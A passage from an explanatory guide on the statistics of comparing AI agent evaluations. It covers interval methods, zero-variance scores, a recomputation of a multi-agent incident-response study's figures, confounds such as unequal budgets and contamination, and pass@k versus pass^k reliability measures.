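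The best remedy is more runs. If that is impossible, the evaluator can shuffle the system labels separately within each task. With 100 tasks and three attempts per system on each, there are so many possible shuffles that the floor on the p-value disappears. This tests the null hypothesis that the two systems have the same chance of success on every task. It also assumes that attempts within a run are independent, so a server fault that lowered scores across one whole run could still produce a false positive.

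### Small benchmarks

Many evaluators calculate an interval for accuracy as p ± 1.96 standard errors, where p is the observed share of the N tasks solved and the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / N). This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well such intervals work on small benchmarks.

Each experiment used 100 randomly drawn true accuracies and 200 simulated sets of results for each accuracy at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. Knowing the true accuracies made it possible to check how often the intervals contained them. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

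The formula fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a system solves 19 of 20 tasks, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If it solves all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to solve every similar task.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval instead. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes before seeing the data, and in theirs every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After S successes in N tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), and its middle 95% is the interval. For 20 successes out of 20, this runs from 84% to 99.9%. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian alternative they also recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. Bin and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their agents' success rates.

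The same approach can estimate the probability that one system is better than another. If A solves 50 of 100 tasks in a single run and B solves 52, the evaluator can draw random accuracies from the two Beta distributions and count how often B's is higher, which is about 61% of the time. This calculation ignores that both systems attempted the same tasks. For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues use a model that also estimates the correlation between the systems. Their model for questions that come in groups was the only method they tested that gave accurate intervals for such questions at all benchmark sizes.

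Part of the Bayesian advantage comes from the design of the simulation. In the main single-system experiment, the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so its intervals had to contain the true accuracy at the stated rate on average. In other tests where this assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the CLT ones, especially on small benchmarks. The 92.5% figure is an average over all accuracies, and the usual formula works better for a system that solves about half of 100 tasks than for one that solves nearly all of them.

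These results concern generalized accuracy, so they don't undermine the t-based intervals for the ten run scores of A, B and C. The simple Beta formula assumes one attempt per task, so an evaluator should not enter B's ten runs as 520 successes in 1,000 attempts.

### Scores that never change

Suppose A had scored exactly 50 in all ten runs. Welch's t-test against B would still work, because B's variance alone would give a standard error of 0.56 tasks, with t = 3.59 on 9 degrees of freedom (p = 0.006). Cohen's d would be 1.60, using a pooled standard deviation that comes entirely from B. Glass's Δ with A as the control would be undefined because it divides by A's standard deviation, which is zero. Welch's ANOVA would also be undefined because it divides by each system's variance.

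If each system's score were constant across runs, the within-system variance would be zero. With three systems at 50, 52 and 54, for example, the formulas for t, F and d would all divide by zero, and the software would report infinity or an error. If the constant scores were also equal, the formulas would give 0 / 0. Rounding errors can instead produce an implausibly large number that looks like a real result. Near-constant scores cause a milder version of this problem, as in the emotion survey by Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues.

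A permutation test would still give a p-value, but it would be meaningless if the ten runs were copies of one run. The evaluator should read the raw outputs before trying another test. If the outputs match character for character, a cache may have returned saved answers, and the ten runs count as one observation. If the outputs are error messages, the fault may lie in the test software. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, describes an early version of its software that merged the whole dialogue into a single prompt. Nearly every task failed because of the output format, before the agent reached the reasoning the study was meant to test.

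If the outputs differ but the scores match, the grader may be too coarse to detect the differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that gave different trajectories the same score, so the stable scores reflected the scorer's consistency rather than the agent's. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, two groups of tasks passed in every run even though the agent had labelled its medical orders differently. A grader can be right to ignore such differences if they are harmless. If they matter, the evaluator needs a finer score or harder tasks.

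When the outputs are valid and the scores really are constant, the evaluator should report the exact difference and the number of runs, and leave out t, F and d. Ten identical scores don't prove that the system never varies. If each run had a 26% chance of giving a different score, ten runs would still all match about 5% of the time. Three runs would match that often even if the chance were 63%.

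## What a significant difference does and does not establish

A very small p-value shows that two systems' scores differ by more than run-to-run variation would produce, but not why they differ or whether the score measures anything useful. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) used almost all of the procedure described so far: ANOVA over three conditions, Bonferroni-corrected t-tests and Cohen's d, which reached 42.6.

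The study is about incident response, which means diagnosing and fixing faults in running software. All 348 trials used the same incident, a fault in an authentication service, and the reference solution was to roll the service back to v2.3.0. The single-agent system made one call to a language model. The multi-agent system made three, covering the root cause, the actions to take and their risks. Both used TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters and is much smaller than the models behind current agents. A third condition represented an engineer working without AI. It simulated the engineer's time from practitioners' estimates and produced no recommendations.

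Drammeh's Decision Quality score runs from 0 to 1. It combines a recommendation's validity (whether an operator could carry it out), specificity (whether it contains details such as version numbers and commands) and correctness (how many words it shares with the reference solution).

| Condition | Trials analysed | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engineer | 116 | 0 | 0 |
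| Single agent | 115 | 0.403 | 0.023 |
| Multi-agent | 116 | 0.692 | 0.000 |

A typical single-agent answer was to investigate recent changes and review system metrics. The multi-agent system recommended rolling the service back to v2.3.0 and gave the command to do it. Drammeh counted 100% of the multi-agent answers as actionable, compared with 1.7% of the single-agent ones, and concluded that production use requires multi-agent orchestration. Drammeh also says the lack of variation would let companies offer service-level agreements, which are contractual promises about performance.

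Drammeh lists the main limits as the use of one incident, one small model and a simulated baseline, and the lack of any human check on the scores. The prompts, temperature and random seed were fixed. Drammeh plans a follow-up with at least five kinds of incident, larger models, and 10 to 15 engineers rating 50 of the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

### Checking the arithmetic

The means, standard deviations and numbers of trials are enough to recompute the ANOVA. The between-system sum of squares is 28.0, which gives a mean square of 14.0 on 2 degrees of freedom. All the within-system variation comes from the single agent, so that sum of squares is 114 × 0.023² = 0.0603. Dividing it by 344 degrees of freedom gives a mean square of 0.000175, so F is about 80,000. Because the published figures are rounded, F could be anywhere from roughly 76,000 to 84,000.

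The published F of 18,472 would require a single-agent standard deviation of about 0.048, twice the printed one. But it fits a comparison of the two AI systems alone, which gives an F of about 18,300 (17,400 to 19,300 allowing for rounding). The calculation may therefore have omitted the simulated engineer. The published degrees of freedom, 2 and 345, are for a test of three groups and all 348 trials, although Drammeh had removed one trial.

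The d of 42.6 is for the multi-agent system against the simulated engineer. Both have a standard deviation of zero, so d and the t-test are undefined for that pair. The 42.6 comes from dividing the gap of 0.692 by 0.0162, which is the pooled standard deviation of a different pair, the single-agent and multi-agent systems. For those two systems, d is 0.289 / 0.0162 = 17.8. Even this value is not very informative, because it mostly reflects how rarely a small model changed its answer to one fixed question.

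The 80-fold improvement in specificity and the 140-fold improvement in correctness have a similar weakness. The single-agent mean and standard deviation are consistent with 113 trials scoring exactly 0.400, the score for a valid but entirely generic answer, and two scoring near 0.58. If the scores were distributed this way, both ratios divide by an average that depends on only two trials. Both ratios would have roughly doubled if one of those trials had also scored 0.400, and the denominators would have been zero if both had.

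Correcting these figures does not change the basic result. The multi-agent system scored 0.692 in every run, which appears to be higher than any of the single agent's scores, so its advantage on this incident under this scoring rule is real.

### What could have produced the difference

The omnibus test was almost certain to reject the null hypothesis of three equal means, because the simulated engineer recommends nothing and therefore scores zero by design. About 83% of the between-system sum of squares comes from the gap between the simulated engineer and the two AI systems. Only the comparison between the two AI systems provides evidence about orchestration.

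Those two systems differed in more than the number of agents. The printed multi-agent prompts ask for version numbers and name v2.3.0, which the scoring rule rewards, while the printed single-agent prompt does not name it. Drammeh writes that the context shared by both systems named the version, so the printed single-agent prompt may be incomplete. If it is complete, the single agent could only have guessed the version, and the experiment mainly shows that a model repeats a detail it has been given.

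Drammeh attributes the advantage to short, specialised prompts and a structured sequence of steps. That may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effects of those features from those of the extra information or the extra calls. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same facts and the same request for version numbers. Another would let a single agent make three calls, since repeated calls can help even without dividing the work. The number of calls is probably the smaller concern, because both systems took about 40 seconds per trial.

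The claim about consistency goes furthest beyond the data. Even if the 116 trials were independent, identical results in all of them would be compatible with a 2.5% chance of a different result on each trial. With a fixed seed, the trials may have been near copies of one another. They also could not show how the score varies between incidents, which a company would need to know before signing an agreement.

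Drammeh expects the lack of variation to persist with larger models, but also predicts that they might raise the single agent's score from 0.40 to 0.60 and the multi-agent score from 0.69 to 0.85. The two single-agent answers near 0.58 appear to be the 1.7% that counted as actionable. At an average of 0.60, most single-agent answers would probably count as well, and the contrast between 100% and 1.7% would largely disappear.

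Augment Code, which sells a platform for running agents, nevertheless cites the zero variance across 116 trials without mentioning the finding's limits. The citation appears in a guide that explains why multi-agent architecture beats single-agent for incident response.

*ARGUS* (2026), a study of an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes (software for running applications across many machines), has the opposite weakness. It covers ten incidents but ran each only once, so it can't measure run-to-run variation, which the paper assumes is small. The study did fix the expected evidence and scoring rubric before any run, and a practising on-call engineer settled disputed scores. Drammeh's 116 trials per system would have been enough to run 58 incidents twice each.

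### The trial that took 4,009 seconds

One single-agent trial timed out after 4,009 seconds. Drammeh removed it as an outlier, which left a mean single-agent latency of 41.6 seconds. With the trial included, the mean is 75.8 seconds, and the two systems no longer look equally fast.

Welch's test would not have found a significant difference in latency with or without the timeout. With it included, the gap is about 35 seconds but t is only 1.04. One extreme value among n raises the mean by about D / n, where D is its distance from the other values. It also raises the standard deviation to about D / √n, so the standard error of the mean becomes about D / n as well. Since t is roughly the ratio of these two quantities, it stays close to 1 however slow the trial was, and a two-hour timeout would have given almost the same value.

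A report can give the mean latency with and without the timeout, and the number of timeouts. Removing the timed-out trial also affects the quality score. If Drammeh had counted it as a failure and scored it zero, the single agent's mean would have stayed at about 0.40, but its standard deviation would have risen from 0.023 to 0.044, and F would have fallen from 80,000 to about 22,000.

The paper excludes the single agent's one timeout from the averages but uses it elsewhere to suggest that orchestration prevents cascading failures, since no multi-agent trial timed out. If both systems were equally likely to time out, one timeout would still occur in the single-agent system half the time.

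### What no p-value can detect

No statistical test can distinguish an unfair advantage from a better design, and adding runs does not help. If the means and variances stayed the same, forty runs each of A and B would raise t from 3.0 to 6.0, which would make a wrong explanation seem better supported.

**Unequal budgets.** A multi-agent system usually makes several model calls for each one its baseline makes. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies, in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single pass by one model in 123 comparisons. That lead disappeared in 53 of them when the baseline could also draw several answers, usually combined by a vote. Most of those 53 leads had already been within noise. The nine studies are not a random sample, and six are sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 does not estimate how often such claims fail in general.

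One of the nine papers, by Choi and colleagues, shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote over the agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The full debate system therefore beat a single answer by 4.5 points, even though the discussion itself lowered accuracy by about three points.

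Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into a rule with different requirements for crediting a multi-agent system with a gain and for ruling one out. Crediting a gain requires a baseline that used at least as much of the relevant resource, such as tokens. Ruling one out requires only that a baseline using no more did equally well. The vote in the example reused answers that the debate had already generated, so it rules out a gain from debating. Drammeh's single agent made fewer calls than the multi-agent system, so a multi-agent loss would have been informative, but a win is not enough to credit the coordination.

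*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same token limit for intermediate reasoning. Under that limit, single agents consistently matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts.

Budgets can also differ by default. OpenSec (2026), an incident-response leaderboard, passes no reasoning settings to its models. By default, Kimi K2.5 reasons before answering, using 264 of 285 tokens for reasoning in the example given, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 use no reasoning tokens. OpenSec reports this difference, so readers can allow for it.

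A system may do better because its prompt contains part of the answer, or because the wording reveals which result the researchers expect. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026), a preregistered study of an agent that looks for security weaknesses, reports that cues in the prompt spoiled a pilot comparison meant to measure the effect of removing a critic that reviews the agent's findings. Reading the full prompts side by side can reveal such problems.

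A difference can be statistically significant on a poor metric. Scoring answers by their word overlap with a reference answer rewards a wrong plan that contains the right words. Drammeh gives the example of a rollback recommended during peak traffic. Overlap scoring can also penalise good answers. An answer that gives only the correct rollback matches just four of the nine words in the reference solution and gets 0.50 for correctness. Errors in the answer key can also distort results. Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, made agents look overconfident when they were confident and correct. Almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved on a subset of tasks without known errors.

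A real difference can also be between two methods that both perform badly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model different parts of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 independent calls that used almost as many tokens (p = 0.0004). Random guessing would have scored 25%. Debaters who received messages about unrelated questions scored 24.8%, though they used more tokens, and one call with all the evidence scored 92.5%. The p-value is accurate, but the debate failed to pool the evidence.

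**Contaminated tasks.** A model that saw a benchmark's solutions in training can solve the same tasks in every run, which lowers its run-to-run variance and makes its lead more statistically significant. Familiarity with the scaffold can have a similar effect. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote nano-agent themselves so that none of the models they tested could have trained with it, whereas DeepSWE-preview had trained with the other scaffold they used, R2E-Gym. With each model at its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 scored about the same in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 led by 32 points in nano-agent. Familiarity may explain only part of that change, but a comparison in R2E-Gym alone would not have shown Devstral-2's lead in nano-agent.

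Interleaving the runs keeps a provider's model update from favouring one system, but the result may not hold after the next update.

### Equal means and unequal reliability

The tests in earlier sections compare mean scores, but two systems with the same mean can behave differently. One may solve the same half of the tasks in every run, while another solves each task in half of its runs. The first system's failures are easier to manage because a team can identify the unsolved tasks and give them to people.

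Three measures separate these cases. *Pass@1* is the average success rate for a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If a system succeeds in c of m runs on a task, the usual estimates average all the ways to choose k of those runs:

pass@k = 1 − (m − c choose k) / (m choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (m choose k)

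The evaluator then averages each metric over the tasks. With eight successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 100%, because any five runs include at least three successes. Pass^5 is 22%, because 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no failures.

Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 with the same scaffold at temperature 0 had a similar pass@1 of 35.4%, but a higher pass@5 of about 60.3%.

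Of the invented systems, C has a mean four tasks higher than A's, but A would do better if a task counted only when all five attempts succeeded (pass^5). For a task with success probability p, going from pass@1 to pass^5 lowers the expected score by p − p⁵, which is between one and four times p(1 − p). If outcomes on different tasks are independent, p(1 − p) summed over the 100 tasks is the run-to-run variance. Taking the sample means and variances at face value, A would therefore lose between 1.3 and 5.3 tasks and solve at least 44 in all five attempts, while C would lose at least 15.6 and solve at most 39. C would still be the better choice if a reliable checker could pick out one success from five attempts, since it would then solve at least 69 tasks and A at most 56.

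Rankings of real systems also change with the metric. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 (58.31%) but second on pass^20 (46.89%). Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% in all 20 runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3.

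Readers have to check how a paper defines and estimates these measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which overestimates pass^20 on average. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 attempts on 44 tasks (8.7% of the total), but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses similar notation for different instances of one type of task, so its figures measure whether an agent handles new cases rather than whether it succeeds repeatedly on the same one. With GPT-5.4, two designs with similar success rates scored 45.5 and 15.2 on this measure. The order reversed with two Claude models, and the paper claims no overall advantage for either design.

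Pass@k is also easy to overinterpret. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current system and does not predict or limit what further training could achieve.

A claim about reliability needs its own test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a Wilcoxon test to compare the number of successes on each task between two settings. That test can detect a general rise in success rates, but it does not directly test for a difference in pass^k. To test for that difference, the evaluator can estimate pass^k for each system on every task and apply a paired t-test to the differences.

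### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Find the claim, and check whether the study sampled what the claim covers. A hundred runs on one incident say nothing about variation between incidents.
- Count the independent observations. If the seed was fixed or the outputs are identical, the number of trials may greatly exceed that count.
- Recompute F, the degrees of freedom and d from the means, standard deviations and numbers of runs. Allow for rounding, and treat any d with zero variance in both groups as undefined.
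- Set aside baselines that could not have scored, and look at the comparison between real alternatives.
- Compare calls, tokens, time, tools and cost. A claimed gain from coordination needs a baseline that had at least as much to spend.
- Read both prompts in full, and look for facts or hints that only one system received.
- Read several high-scoring and low-scoring outputs, and decide whether the score ranks them as a user would.
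- Look for removed trials, the rule for removing them and the result with them included.
- Check the dates and model versions, and whether the models could have trained on the tasks or with the scaffold.
- Look for the difference in the benchmark's own units, with an interval, and for pass^k if the system will work without supervision.
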